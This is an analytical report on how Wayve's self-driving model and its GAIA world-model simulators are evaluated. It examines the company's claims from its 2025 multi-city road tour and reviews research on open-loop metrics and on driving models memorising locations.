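GAIA-1 generated different futures from the same opening clip. In one, a white vehicle reversed to give way, and in another, the test car slowed to let that vehicle through. The model's accuracy on London roads outside its training data improved predictably with size. The team forecast the full model's score from models that used less than a twentieth of the computing power. This is good evidence that a larger model would predict video better, but the team didn't test whether it would make a car drive better.

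In March 2025, Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *GAIA-2*, abandoned the fixed vocabulary and the token-by-token prediction. GAIA-2 uses latent diffusion. "Latent" means that the model works on a compressed version of the video, here 384 times smaller than the original, in which ordinary numbers take the place of tokens. "Diffusion" means that it starts from random noise and turns it into a scene by small steps. In training, the team mixed each real number *x* with a random one, ε:

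x_τ = τ · x + (1 − τ) · ε

v = x − ε

The network receives the mixture *x_τ* and predicts *v*, the direction from the noise to the real value *x*. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction. Suppose *x* is 2, the noise is −1 and τ is 0.25. The mixture is −0.25 and *v* is 3. Moving from −0.25 at a rate of 3 for the remaining 0.75 leads to 2, the real value. To generate a new scene, the program starts with pure noise and follows the network's predicted directions for 50 steps.

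Since GAIA-2 works on the whole scene at once, it can keep up to five camera views consistent, so that a van leaving one picture appears in the next. An engineer can set the car's speed and path, the country, the weather, the lanes and traffic lights, and the position of every other road user. The engineer can also use these settings to recreate a recorded drive at night, in snow or through the cameras of a different vehicle. The team hid each setting 80% of the time during training, so GAIA-2 also learned to fill in any that an engineer leaves unset.

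Russell and colleagues scored GAIA-2 on how closely its frames and motion resemble real video and on whether vehicles appear where the engineer put them. All the scores improved over training, but none measures whether a driving model would behave the same way in a generated scene as in a real one. The team acknowledges that the video is sometimes inconsistent, particularly in long or complicated scenes.

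GAIA-3, which Wayve built for evaluation, followed in December 2025. According to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025), it has 15 billion parameters and ten times the training data of GAIA-2. It can generate dangerous variants of ordinary scenes, show the same scene through another vehicle's sensors, and change the lighting or weather while testing for the same behaviour. The data come from nine countries, according to the summary on GitHub. If so, they cover far fewer countries than the driving model's data, and simulated tests for the other countries would be based on guesswork.

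| | GAIA-1 (2023) | GAIA-2 (March 2025) | GAIA-3 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.5 billion, plus 2.6 billion for the video decoder | 8.4 billion | 15 billion |
| Training data | 4,700 hours | About 25 million two-second clips, or some 13,900 hours | Ten times as much as GAIA-2 |
| Places | London | UK, US and Germany | Nine countries, according to the GitHub summary |
| Method | Predicts one token after another | Latent diffusion | Not described in detail |
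| Main purpose | Showing that realistic driving video can be generated and steered | Producing varied scenes on request | Testing driving models |

Wayve does not appear to have released a successor in 2026. That February, Waymo (2026) presented its own world model, also meant for situations its cars have rarely or never encountered.

### Letting the car's mistakes count

Engineers can also run an open-loop test, as Hawke and colleagues did, which compares a driving model's choices with a human's on recordings alone. In a closed-loop test, as on the road, the model's choices change the input it receives next.

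The two kinds of test can rank models in opposite orders. For example, one model might steer 1 cm too far to the right at every decision while another errs by 5 cm, alternately left and right, with neither correcting its errors. In an open-loop test, the first model's error is a fifth of the second's. On the road, at five decisions a second, the first model would be 3 metres off course after a minute, probably in the next lane, while the second would never be more than 5 cm off.

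*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) recounts a study by Dauner and colleagues in which open-loop measures of a car's path failed to predict how well it drove in closed loop. A Waymo team did find a regular relationship between open-loop and closed-loop results as it added data and computing power, but the relationship held only within one family of models, not between different designs. Open-loop scores may therefore help Wayve compare successive versions of its own model, but they are a poor way to compare Wayve with a rival.

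*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports even weaker agreement when the tests cover more simulated towns. Giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain raised the correlation by 13% in the CARLA simulator. That makes sense if most problems come from a few hard moments, which have little effect on an ordinary average.

Wayve's closed-loop simulator is called Ghost Gym. According to the GitHub summary, one part reconstructs a recorded street in three dimensions, so it can show the view from positions the camera never occupied. A second part reproduces the car's onboard software, and a third calculates how the vehicle responds to steering and braking. Engineers can take a real intervention, run the scene again with a new model and see whether it makes the same mistake. They can also keep the scene as a test for later versions.

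Wayve built PRISM-1, a reconstruction model, to supply Ghost Gym with scenes. It works from camera images alone and separates moving objects, such as cyclists and opening car doors, from static ones. Wayve released 101 British and American scenes alongside it for other researchers.

Reconstruction's great advantage over generated video is that it stays close to something that really happened. It is weaker when the test car moves far from the recorded path, because no camera recorded what was there. Also, if other road users simply repeat their recorded movements and the test car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind will run into it. GAIA-3 has a mode with the same limitation, which Wayve calls "world-on-rails", where the test car takes a new path while everything else in the scene stays as it was. This mode is useful for testing whether the model detects a hazard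 from a slightly different angle, but not for testing how it negotiates a narrow street with an oncoming van.

GAIA can also generate other drivers' reactions, though it may show them avoiding collisions too often. When Russell and colleagues made the simulated car veer into oncoming traffic, the approaching vehicle swerved out of its way. GAIA-1 had produced much the same result. Most real drivers might swerve too, but a simulator in which they always do would show some fatal errors as near misses.

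### Checking the simulator against the road

The case for simulation gets stronger as the driving improves. In *Building Worlds to Evaluate Wheels*, a talk about Wayve's work, Kembhavi (2025) points out that a better system takes more miles to measure, and that most of those miles are uneventful. To show with 95% confidence that a car hits trees no more often than American drivers do, Wayve would need about 2.5 billion miles without hitting one.

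Simulation gets around this only if the car behaves in the simulator as it would on the road. Wayve said at GAIA-3's launch that early studies showed simulated tests closely matching real driving, but James's report gives no figures for the match. It does say that the share of synthetic tests that were rejected fell fivefold, which could mean a drop from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. Even a test that looks realistic can give the wrong result. Wayve's 2019 simulator overstated how well Hawke and colleagues' basic model drove.

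A convincing check would run the same driving model through the same situations in simulation and in the real world, then compare the outcomes. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) reports a comparison of this kind by Waabi, a rival developer, which gave its simulator a realism score of 99.7%. Wayve has offered less evidence, but the score is Waabi's own, and an average like this can mislead. If 99.9% of driving is routine, a simulator could get every emergency wrong and still be right 99.9% of the time.

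Wayve is working on the problem with Warwick Manufacturing Group, part of the University of Warwick. According to Zenzic, a British body that supports self-driving projects, their DriveSafeSim project is meant to produce a framework for judging how faithful a simulator is across different conditions and kinds of behaviour. The project builds on DriveSafeAI, a £1.8 million project described in the University of Warwick's *Test environment projects*. The framework is still a goal, and nobody else seems to have a settled one. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about driving. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that building a simulator that closes the gap with the real world remains one of the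 field's main research problems.

Simulation is likely to be least reliable where it would be most valuable. World models learn mostly from competent driving, and Yang, Chitta and colleagues found in *ReSim* that such models struggle to represent dangerous behaviour that is rare in their data. Kendall says synthetic data "recombines" and "magnifies" real data without replacing it. A model trained on footage of snow and of cyclists can generate a cyclist in the snow, but it can't infer what an unfamiliar sign means or how a tram behaves in a city with its own rules.

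The driving model may well share the simulator's gaps, because Wayve trains both on its own recordings. If a certain sign is missing from those recordings, the simulator will never show it, so the driving model cannot fail on it in simulation. GAIA-2 is linked even more closely to the driving model, because engineers can choose its scenes with scenario codes from one of Wayve's driving models. If that model wrongly treats two situations as alike, the test may not distinguish them either.

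Even a perfect simulator would leave one quantity to measure on the road. The overall chance of a crash on a given mile is:

P(crash) = Σₛ P(s) · P(crash | s)

The sum runs over every kind of situation *s*. A simulator can estimate the second factor, how often the car crashes once the situation arises. The first factor, how often the situation arises, varies by city and has to be measured on real streets. Suppose a model crashes in one of every thousand encounters with a cyclist riding the wrong way. The simulated result would be the same for two cities, even if such encounters happen every 10,000 miles in one and every 100 miles in the other. But the model would crash for this reason once every 10 million miles in the first city and once every 100,000 miles in the second.

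## The 2025 test drives: what was done and what was reported

### America and Germany, before the roadshow

Wayve released its figures for America and Germany in March 2025, at about the time the roadshow began. According to James, the model was "approaching" its British level after 500 hours of American data. But a caption to one of Wayve's charts, reprinted by EV Magazine, refers to "parity", and UKTN's *Wayve's AI driving model successfully adapts to US behaviours* described the American performance as equivalent to the British.

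The release drew on three measurements: overall driving performance, the pass rate on American situations, and the training loss. The fivefold and fortyfold gains were in overall driving performance. The pass rate on American situations, such as four-way stops, right turns on red and merges from short slip roads, rose as the training data grew from 10 hours to 500. EV Magazine calls these tests "offroad evaluation", which presumably means that Wayve ran them on recordings or in simulation. A mixture of British and American data lowered the training loss everywhere, including in Germany. That result is encouraging, but Hawke and colleagues had found that errors on recordings only weakly predict driving on the road.

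Neither the captions nor the articles give a unit for the fortyfold rise. The measure is unlikely to be a pass rate, which can't exceed 100% and so would have had to start at 2.5% or lower. It could be the distance between interventions, or a failure rate that fell from 40% to 1%. A reader would also need the number of events behind the figure to judge its precision. If the final American result rested on ten interventions, chance alone would leave a 95% range from about 22-fold to 83-fold.

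The German result needs the most care. Wayve (2025) announced its German expansion in a press release on 3 March, nine days before James's report, so there had probably been few tests. The threefold figure compares the German tests with the first American tests. UKTN reported it as a threefold improvement from adding German and American data, which is a different claim.

A result three times better than the first American one could still be poor. Suppose Wayve measured the distance between interventions in all three countries, and the British figure was 200 km (an invented number). If the fortyfold rise brought the American figure up to the British one, the first American tests had an intervention every 5 km and the German tests had one every 15 km, about a thirteenth of the British distance. If the fortyfold rise came on top of the fivefold one, the first American figure was 1 km and the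 German figure was 3 km. The March results therefore support the idea that experience of one foreign country helps with the next, but they also suggest that the model first drove far worse in a new country than it did in Britain.

Changing the car also hurt performance. The model improved eightfold on a new type of vehicle after 100 hours of data from that vehicle, so its first drives in it were presumably much worse. The roadshow may have avoided this problem. The cars that journalists describe from Detroit and Leonberg were both Ford Mustang Mach-Es, and if the rest were too, the model drove much the same vehicle throughout the tour.

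### What Wayve found in Japan

Wayve published similar figures for Japan on 22 October 2025 (date from MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, announces adoption of Embodied AI for Japan's complex driving environments*). The car completed its first drives there on the first day. Within a month, according to EVMagz, performance had doubled with "only 1% locally collected data". Within three months, Wayve had a new "global baseline model" with 2% Japanese data. Wayve said this model drove consistently well in every market the company had tested.

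The percentages seem to be shares of the whole training set. If so, converting them into hours requires knowing its size. One percent of 50,000 hours would be 500 hours, the same as in America, while 1% of a million hours would be 10,000. UKTN (2025) describes the measure that doubled only as the company's "internal metric".

EVMagz also lists the gains in each country after this work:

| Country | Reported gain, "up to" | Multiple of the earlier level |
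|---|---|---|
| Japan | 275% | 3.75 |
| United States | 210% | 3.1 |
| Germany | 190% | 2.9 |
| United Kingdom | 150% | 2.5 |

A small amount of Japanese driving data is unlikely to have made the car two and a half times better in Britain. The new baseline probably also included other improvements, such as a larger network or better-chosen recordings. If so, some of the gain in Japan came from those improvements, and the table can't separate their effect from that of the local data.

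Still, a doubling is much less than a fortyfold rise. One explanation is that the model was better prepared for Japan than it had been for America, which would be good evidence for Wayve's approach. Japan may also have been an easier step in one respect, because people there drive on the left, as they do in Britain. Without a common measure, it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

The roadshow's zero-shot drives took place before any such local gain. In America and Japan, Wayve could return with better-trained software after a few weeks, but in each town on the tour the model had to rely on its existing training. Most of those towns were in countries where it had already had some training, so the drop in quality should have been smaller than on the first day in America.

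### Ninety cities in ninety days

By 9 June 2025, Wayve had finished the first three legs of the roadshow, in Europe, North America and Asia. In a post that day, it reported over 10,000 hours of supervised driving, half of them in dense urban areas. The routes included hairpin bends in the Swiss Alps, storm-soaked highways in Montana, farm tracks in Italy and the back streets of Yokohama.

Divided evenly, 10,000 hours would give each of the 90 cities 111 hours, enough for a thorough visit. The daily average is also 111 hours, which would take 14 cars driving eight hours each. That is a lot of cars for a tour, so the total may include routine testing in places where Wayve already had a fleet. London was one of the 90 cities. If London and three other home areas accounted for 6,000 of the hours, which is only a guess, the remaining 86 cities would average about 47 hours each. Some would have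 had much less, and the driving on Montana's highways was not in any city.

Hours are also an awkward unit for comparing places, because an hour of driving may cover 10 km in a London traffic jam and 110 km on a motorway. Wayve gave no distance for the tour, so outsiders cannot convert the total hours into kilometres, the usual basis for an intervention rate.

Wayve described the cities' novelty in percentages. With 90 cities, each percentage matches only one whole number:

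| Group | Share of the 90 | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| New to Wayve's test fleet | 62% | 56 |
| Only sparse data from carmakers or other partners | 47% | 42 |
| No prior data | 14% | 13 |
| More than sparse data (the remainder) | 39% | 35 |

The first row overlaps with the others because it counts cities where Wayve had never run its AI Driver, regardless of whether it had recordings from them. The AI Driver had already driven in the other 34 cities. The post's title, *Driving the World, Sight Unseen*, therefore strictly fits 13 of the 90 cities. It loosely fits another 42, depending on what "sparse" means, which the post doesn't define.

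### The thirteen cities with no data

These 13 cities are the cleanest test of whether the model can drive in a city it has never seen, because it can't have learned their streets from its recordings. Wayve doesn't appear to have reported separate results for them, and the June post gives no intervention rate for any group of cities. Simone Fabris, who was Wayve's vice president of product and delivery, shows the 13 beside the 42 cities with sparse data in the conference slides *Driving Change* (Fabris, 2025). Fabris says that early results show "strong zero-shot adaptability", but also gives no number.

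The comparison would have been simple to make. At the average of 111 hours per city, the 13 cities would have had about 1,440 hours of driving. This should be enough to estimate their overall intervention rate, if not the rate in each city, and to compare it with the rate in the 35 cities that Wayve knew better. Even a quarter of that, 360 hours, would be useful.

Fabris names two of the 13, Varese and Minato. Varese is a city north-west of Milan. The best-known Minato is a ward of central Tokyo, next to Chiyoda. "No data" may be literally true of the ward, if none of the Tokyo fleet's recordings came from inside its boundary. But its signs, lane markings and driving habits are the same as in the rest of central Tokyo. Varese is a much better example of a new place, though the model may have been trained on a good deal of driving elsewhere in Italy.

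Seattle and Vancouver are the two examples of cities with sparse data. Both are large, and Wayve now has an office in Vancouver, so an office in a city doesn't imply that Wayve's cars had recorded much there.

### The other four hundred or so

Wayve said in June that the tour would go next to the American East Coast and then return to Europe and Japan. To get from 90 cities to 506 by the end of December, it had to add 416 in 205 days, or about two a day, twice the earlier pace. Wayve may have sent out more cars or made shorter visits. If the fleet kept driving 111 hours a day, the average fell to about 55 hours per new city, but Wayve doesn't appear to have published total hours for these months.

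The main account of the whole tour is the background note at the end of the February 2026 release, in which Wayve divides the cities by how much local driving data it had:

- no prior local data in 219 cities
- fewer than 10 km in 260 cities
- less than 100 km in "a further 81"

The three groups add up to 560 cities, more than the total of 506. The 260 most likely include the 219, since a city with no data also has fewer than 10 km. In that case, 41 cities had some data but less than 10 km, 81 had between 10 and 100 km, and the remaining 165 had 100 km or more. Separate groups would require a tour of 560 cities, which is unlikely because Wayve wrote "more than 500".

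On this reading, Wayve had less than 100 km of local data for 341 of the 506 cities, or about two thirds. A hundred kilometres takes a few hours to drive and covers at most a fraction of a large city's streets. The count of 341 cities is the most impressive figure in the release, and it supports Wayve's statement that it didn't prepare the model city by city. The release gives no comparable breakdown of how well the car drove.

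The later cities also seem to have been less familiar than the early ones. If 13 of the 219 cities without prior data were among the first 90, the other 206 were among the next 416, so the share without data rose from 14% to almost 50%. But Wayve may have counted differently in February, and it doesn't say whether "prior" means before the tour began or before each visit. The difference matters because the test cars record as they drive. Dickmann notes that the computers in the car he rode in logged data for later training, so a city visited in April could have supplied training data by the autumn.

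#### Which cities, and what counts as one

Neither the June post nor the February release contains a full list of the cities. The most likely place for one is the "Global Road Trip" page, where Wayve invites home-page visitors to watch the journey through hundreds of cities. A list would let local people check whether the car had been tested in their town or had only passed through.

Neither statement defines a city either. Fabris's slides refer to "90 major cities", but the 90 include Schwyz, a small Swiss town. Listing Minato and Chiyoda separately is reasonable, because each of central Tokyo's 23 wards has its own mayor and calls itself a city in English. Counting all 23 would be defensible, but Tokyo would then count 23 times as much as London if London counts once. Wayve could settle the question by reporting how many separate urban areas it visited.

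#### Routes

Wayve hasn't explained in either statement how it chose the roads. The best description of a single visit is Tech Brew's *UK-based self-driving startup Wayve takes its tech on the road* (2025), whose reporter rode along a preplanned 20-minute route in Detroit that September. The car handled at least one awkward moment by itself, waiting for a cyclist to cross before turning right. Planning a route in advance is normal for a demonstration and doesn't involve giving the software a map of it, but it lets the company leave out junctions where the car has driven badly. It isn't clear whether the ordinary test drives in Detroit also followed planned routes.

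Wayve was more open about its routes in 2021, when it took a model trained in London to Cambridge, Coventry, Leeds, Liverpool and Manchester for three weeks. Virgin's *Wayve tests autonomous cars in new cities* reports that the company picked cities and routes that differed in layout, traffic density and difficulty. The Manchester routes had more pedestrians, bus lanes and traffic lights, and the Leeds routes had almost four times as many cycle lanes. Describing 500 cities this way would be harder, but a sample would be enough.

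The June post has information on continents, light, weather and road types for the first 90 cities. The February release has nothing similar for the full tour.

#### Interventions and crashes

Neither statement reports how often the safety operators took over or whether there were any crashes. The February release attributes "that performance" to the variety of Wayve's training data, but the only performance it reports is having driven in a city.

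Rides by people outside the company can't supply the missing information. In Detroit, the car had already stopped at the junction before the operator took over at the roadworks, so the takeover got it moving again and probably didn't prevent a collision.

Dickmann's ride in Leonberg went better. It began before sunrise, in temperatures just below freezing, and covered old town centres, country roads and the A8 motorway at up to 120 km/h. He got ready to intervene several times, mostly in narrow streets, but each time the car slowed early and got through. He mentions no takeover. But Wayve has its German test centre in Leonberg, so the ride is evidence of how well the software drives near that centre, not of how it drove in Varese.

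Both drives were short and had Wayve staff on board, and one included a takeover. Two such drives can't support a meaningful intervention rate.

### Did the model stay the same all year?

Wayve reports "Zero retraining" for the first 90 cities and says it used the same foundation model for every drive. In June it promised the same for all 500.

Wayve's other announcements make this hard to accept for the whole year without more detail. In the spring, Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Wayve would add Japanese driving to the foundation model's training data. By October, Wayve had built the new global baseline, with large gains in four countries. In December, Dickmann described the model as "updated continuously" with data from test cars and partners. Wayve could have kept an old version for the roadshow, as in a controlled test, while developing new ones elsewhere, but a company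 preparing a product would have little reason to spend months testing software it had already replaced.

The February wording would also fit a series of updated models, none of them tuned to a city. Carmakers will want updates too, and a new model that works in every market is a good result, but updates would change what the total of 506 means. If the model changed in July, no single set of weights drove in all the cities, and a success in November wouldn't show that the March version could have driven the same streets. An update might also have made the car worse in a city it had already visited, which Wayve could have discovered only by going back or by testing on recordings.

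A version number beside each city would settle most of this. Wayve could publish that without revealing anything about how the model works.

### What a full report would contain

The table covers what Wayve has made public in the June post, the February release and Fabris's slides. "No" means none of the three contains the figure.

| Figure | First 90 cities | All 500 or more |
|---|---|---|
| List of cities | A few names | No |
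| Definition of a city | No | No |
| Total supervised hours | Over 10,000 | No |
| Share of hours in dense urban areas | Half | No |
| Total distance | No | No |
| Hours or distance in each city | No | No |
| Cities new to the test fleet | 62% | No |
| Cities with no prior local data | 14% | 219 |
| Cities with little local data | 47% "sparse", undefined | Yes, under 10 km and under 100 km, but the groups seem to overlap |
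| How Wayve chose the routes | No | No |
| Weather, light and road types | Some material | No |
| Number of interventions | No | No |
| Reasons for interventions | No | No |
| Number of crashes | No | No |
| Separate results for cities with no prior data | No | No |
| Model version used in each city | Wayve says one model, without retraining | No; Wayve says "a single global AI Driver model" |
| Check of the results by an outside body | No | No |

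## How to tell general skill from memory of places

A low intervention rate would not by itself show that Wayve's model can drive anywhere, because a network may do well on a street by remembering it. Wayve wrote in its June 2025 post that its model "doesn't memorise routes", but a network can memorise without anyone intending it to. If the training data holds fifty passes through one junction, the network can reduce its loss by linking the shop on the corner with the path that all fifty drivers took. It will then drive well there even where the lane markings have worn away. At a similar junction in another town, without that shop, the network has to work out the path from the road itself.

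This is a form of data leakage, which can make a test far too easy. The review *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines leakage as information that enters training but would not usually be available when the model is in use.

### Setting up a fair test

The first precaution is to keep training and test locations apart and to measure the gap in metres. Splitting the data by recording can put the same junction in both sets, filmed on different days. Splitting by city name is also unreliable, because neighbouring Tokyo wards count as separate cities.

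A second model can be trained with some places removed from the training data, and both models should be tested on the same scenes, because one of two separate test sets may be easier. Another useful baseline is a small network that receives the car's speed and recent path but no camera images, so it cannot recognise a place. If this network also gets worse when those places are removed from its training data, something other than visual memory is responsible for that part of the decline in performance.

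Results should also be reported by place. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a model trained only on Boston and tested in three districts of Singapore. Its planned paths led to a collision in 0.10% of cases in Queenstown, 0.45% in One-North and 0.51% in Holland Village, compared with 0.01% in Boston. A single figure for Singapore would have hidden the fivefold difference between Queenstown and Holland Village.

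Open-loop measures can mislead here too. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) tuned a planner on three cities and tested it in a fourth. Its planned paths had less sideways error, but it drove worse in closed loop. Two other methods scored well on sideways error partly because they planned almost no movement.

### What happened when researchers kept the places apart

The most thorough test of this kind is *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026), which examined NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark built from recorded drives in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In NAVSIM's standard version, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

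NAVSIM asks a model for one plan covering the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that plan while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. As *S2Planner* (2026) points out, the model gets no chance to revise the plan on the way. The score for each scene is:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable surface. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap to a possible collision, and C measures comfort. EP is progress along the route, which *NAVSIM* (2024) measures against an estimate of how far the car could safely have gone. A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and is otherwise perfect scores 11/12, or about 92 out of 100. If the same plan takes the car off the drivable surface, DAC is 0 and so is the score.

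Poh and colleagues split the training and test data again, this time by region, which cut the geographic overlap to 0.2%. They trained each model once on the original split and once on the new one, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The version trained on the original split could still have trained on other drives past the same places.

| Model | Input | Original training | Places kept apart | Loss | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
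|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | Cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 (a gain) |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | Own speed and path only | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The last two columns are the best evidence that memory is responsible. Poh and colleagues counted a training drive as having passed a spot if it came within 5 metres of it in roughly the same direction. DiffusionDrive's original version was 6.9 points better at spots a training drive had passed and only 0.7 points better everywhere else. If its training data had made it a better driver in general, it should have kept most of its lead on unfamiliar streets.

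The familiar places were probably not harder or otherwise unusual, because the blind baseline's loss was nearly the same in both groups. The pattern also holds within individual cities. In Pittsburgh, DiffusionDrive lost 16.1 points where a training drive had passed and 2.7 where none had. Poh and colleagues traced Latent TransFuser's odd gain on unfamiliar streets to about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore.

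The losses would have looked much smaller if each version had been scored on its own test set, as benchmarks usually require. Latent TransFuser would have lost 0.3 points, and the blind baseline would have gained 2.3.

Most of the loss came from scenes with a score of zero. DiffusionDrive's share of these scenes rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, while its average in the other scenes fell only from 92.5 to 91.1. Some of the zeros came from small errors. In one Pittsburgh scene, a plan a few decimetres further left lowered the score from 98 to 0, and about half of DrivoR's loss came from leaving the road by less than half a metre. A car that replans several times a second might correct such an error before its supervisor noticed, so we can't calculate the number of extra interventions from a six-point loss.

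#### Maps of streets the cameras could not see

DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also predict a map of their surroundings from a single moment of sensor data. About 65% of the mapped area was out of view, either outside the camera images or behind something. Poh and colleagues scored the maps by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true maps by the area covered by either, so a perfect map scores 1.

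With the original training, DiffusionDrive scored 0.66 for visible road and 0.65 for hidden road, and it drew the centre lines of hidden lanes slightly better than those of visible ones. A model can predict some hidden road, since most streets continue beyond a parked lorry, but it should be less accurate there than on visible road. The version trained and tested on separate places was less accurate on hidden road, scoring 0.48 there and 0.54 for visible road.

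Poh and colleagues tested whether models memorise maps because they are trained to draw them. They repeated the training without the map task, using one run of each version. DiffusionDrive still lost 5.5 points, almost the same as before, while Latent TransFuser's drop grew from 3.5 points to 5.8. DrivoR, which never had a map task, lost 3.4 points. Wayve's model could therefore store a rough map of familiar streets in its weights even though Wayve doesn't use an HD map.

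### The opposite result from Pittsburgh

Three months earlier, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, had concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to explain high scores. When they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested the model only there, its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. A similar test with two simulated towns in CARLA also showed no loss.

When Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser, the models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. The blind baseline lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

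The two studies differ mainly in their tests. Löwens and colleagues used a newer, two-stage version of NAVSIM. The first stage starts from a recorded scene. The second shows the model artificial views from positions the recording car never occupied, where a remembered path may help less. Poh and colleagues used only recorded scenes and leave open whether memory helps in artificial ones.

That may not be the whole explanation, because the recorded scenes also count towards the two-stage score. On those scenes alone, Poh and colleagues' two models lost 16 and 19 points. DrivoR may depend less on memory than they do, but Poh and colleagues didn't include it in their Pittsburgh experiment. The sample is also small, with 174 recorded Pittsburgh scenes from 19 drives. Poh and colleagues' 95% ranges for the losses on these scenes were 13 to 17 points wide, so a rise of 3.7 points could easily be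 chance. The Pittsburgh result is a reason to doubt that every model memorises to the same degree, but it is weak evidence that DrivoR doesn't memorise at all.

Another experiment by Löwens and colleagues helps explain why memory could help so much in NAVSIM. They replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored information from earlier drives past the same spot, so the model had information about the street but not about current traffic. It scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA with longer routes and more demanding traffic, the same substitution cut the share of routes completed successfully from 30.5% to 9.5%. Information about the street is nearly enough for a four-second plan in NAVSIM. A test drive through a city is much closer to Bench2Drive because the car also has to respond to other traffic, so memory of the street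 alone would probably not be enough to complete one.

### From Boston to Singapore

A model can also fail in a new city because it has learned the wrong habits. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, using a method they call NOMAD. They first trained a driving program to imitate human drivers in 3,200 short scenes from Boston. In simulated Singapore traffic, the program reached its goal in only 42% of scenes.

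They then let the program practise on Singapore's streets without showing it any human driving from there. A simulator used the city's lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density to set up scenes, and copies of the program drove all the vehicles, a method known as self-play. Each copy earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. With so simple a reward, the program might have found strange ways to drive, so training maximised:

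J = J_reward − 0.08 · KL( π₀ ‖ π )

J_reward is the usual reinforcement-learning objective, π₀ is the program trained in Boston, and π is the new program being trained. The second term penalises the new program for dropping actions to which the Boston program gave high probability.

After a billion simulated steps, the success rate in Singapore rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on which saved version Wang and colleagues chose. The share of scenes in which the car failed by leaving the road fell from 36% to 0.9%. Training by imitation on 3,200 scenes of human driving in Singapore achieved a success rate of only 55%.

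Extra practice alone doesn't explain the gain. When the program practised in Boston instead, it improved in Singapore but levelled off far below the version that had practised on Singapore's map. A program trained in Singapore drove on the left in Boston and met another vehicle head-on.

These results come from simulation, and the program had no cameras. It received the positions of lanes, road edges and nearby vehicles directly, so it never had to read a sign or detect a cyclist in the dark. Each scene lasted nine seconds. The program's 94% success rate doesn't mean that it drove better than people, because the recorded human drives, which succeeded 88% of the time, had been converted into the program's coarse steps. Wang and colleagues say they are not claiming that the program is ready for the road.

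Citing a Wayve post about the roadshow, they also write that large foundation models can manage zero-shot driving in cities "close enough to the training distribution", but that cities with distinctly different traffic patterns require recordings of local human driving. They did not test Wayve's software, and Waymo, a competitor, funds Wang's work. Still, the comment fits Wayve's experience in America, where local data helped a great deal. The claim is weak, though, unless someone defines "close enough" before the test, because otherwise a city can be classed as close or different according to how well the car drove there.

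### What carries over to Wayve

We can infer little about Wayve's model from the size of these losses. NAVSIM draws on a collection with about 120 hours of full sensor data from four cities (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, *ReDrive*, 2026), while Wayve's training data spans more than 70 countries. That variety should help. In *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026), a model trained on 63,000 varied scenes did better on a new dataset than one trained on 200,000 scenes from a single area, although the test measured how well the models judged the complexity of scenes, not how well they drove.

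How a driving model's vision network is pretrained also affects how well the model drives in new cities. *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of a planner that differ only in this pretraining. Performance dropped a lot in new cities when the vision network had been pretrained on labelled photographs, especially where driving conventions differed, but dropped less when it had been pretrained on unlabelled images. Wayve hasn't disclosed enough about its vision training to show which result is more relevant to its model.

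On the other hand, a larger network can store more details, and Wayve's fleets have driven some streets in London many times. DrivoR, the strongest of Poh and colleagues' models, still lost points at familiar places. Wayve's model very likely has at least some advantage on its home streets.

If Wayve's count is right, memory of streets cannot explain the drives in the 219 cities where it had no prior local data. Memory can explain only a little where Wayve had less than 10 km of data. In a city with 1,000 km of streets, 10 km is 1%. But if the test drive and the drives that collected the data all kept to the same 50 km of main roads, perhaps 20% of the test drive could be on familiar streets. Poh and colleagues' findings therefore don't refute Wayve's claim, but mainly cast doubt on any average over all 506 cities, because good results in the 165 or so cities where Wayve probably had at least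 100 km of data could hide worse results in the others.

### A test of the 506-city claim

Wayve could settle much of this with a modest test:

1. An outside body draws 30 cities at random from the full list, 20 where Wayve had at least 100 km of local data and 10 where it had none. It also picks the routes, between random addresses and at different times of day.
2. Wayve freezes the model and searches its training data, including partners' recordings, for anything from the 30 cities. The search should cover synthetic scenes too. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CityGen*, improved a Singapore-trained system's detection of objects in Boston by generating images in the style of unlabelled Boston footage.
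3. Wayve trains a second model in the same way, but without any data from the 20 familiar cities.
4. Both models drive the same routes in the same type of car, in random order, and the operators don't know which is driving.
5. Outside reviewers watch the recordings and sort the interventions by cause, without knowing which model was driving.
6. Wayve publishes the distance, interventions and crashes for each city and each model, including the worst results.

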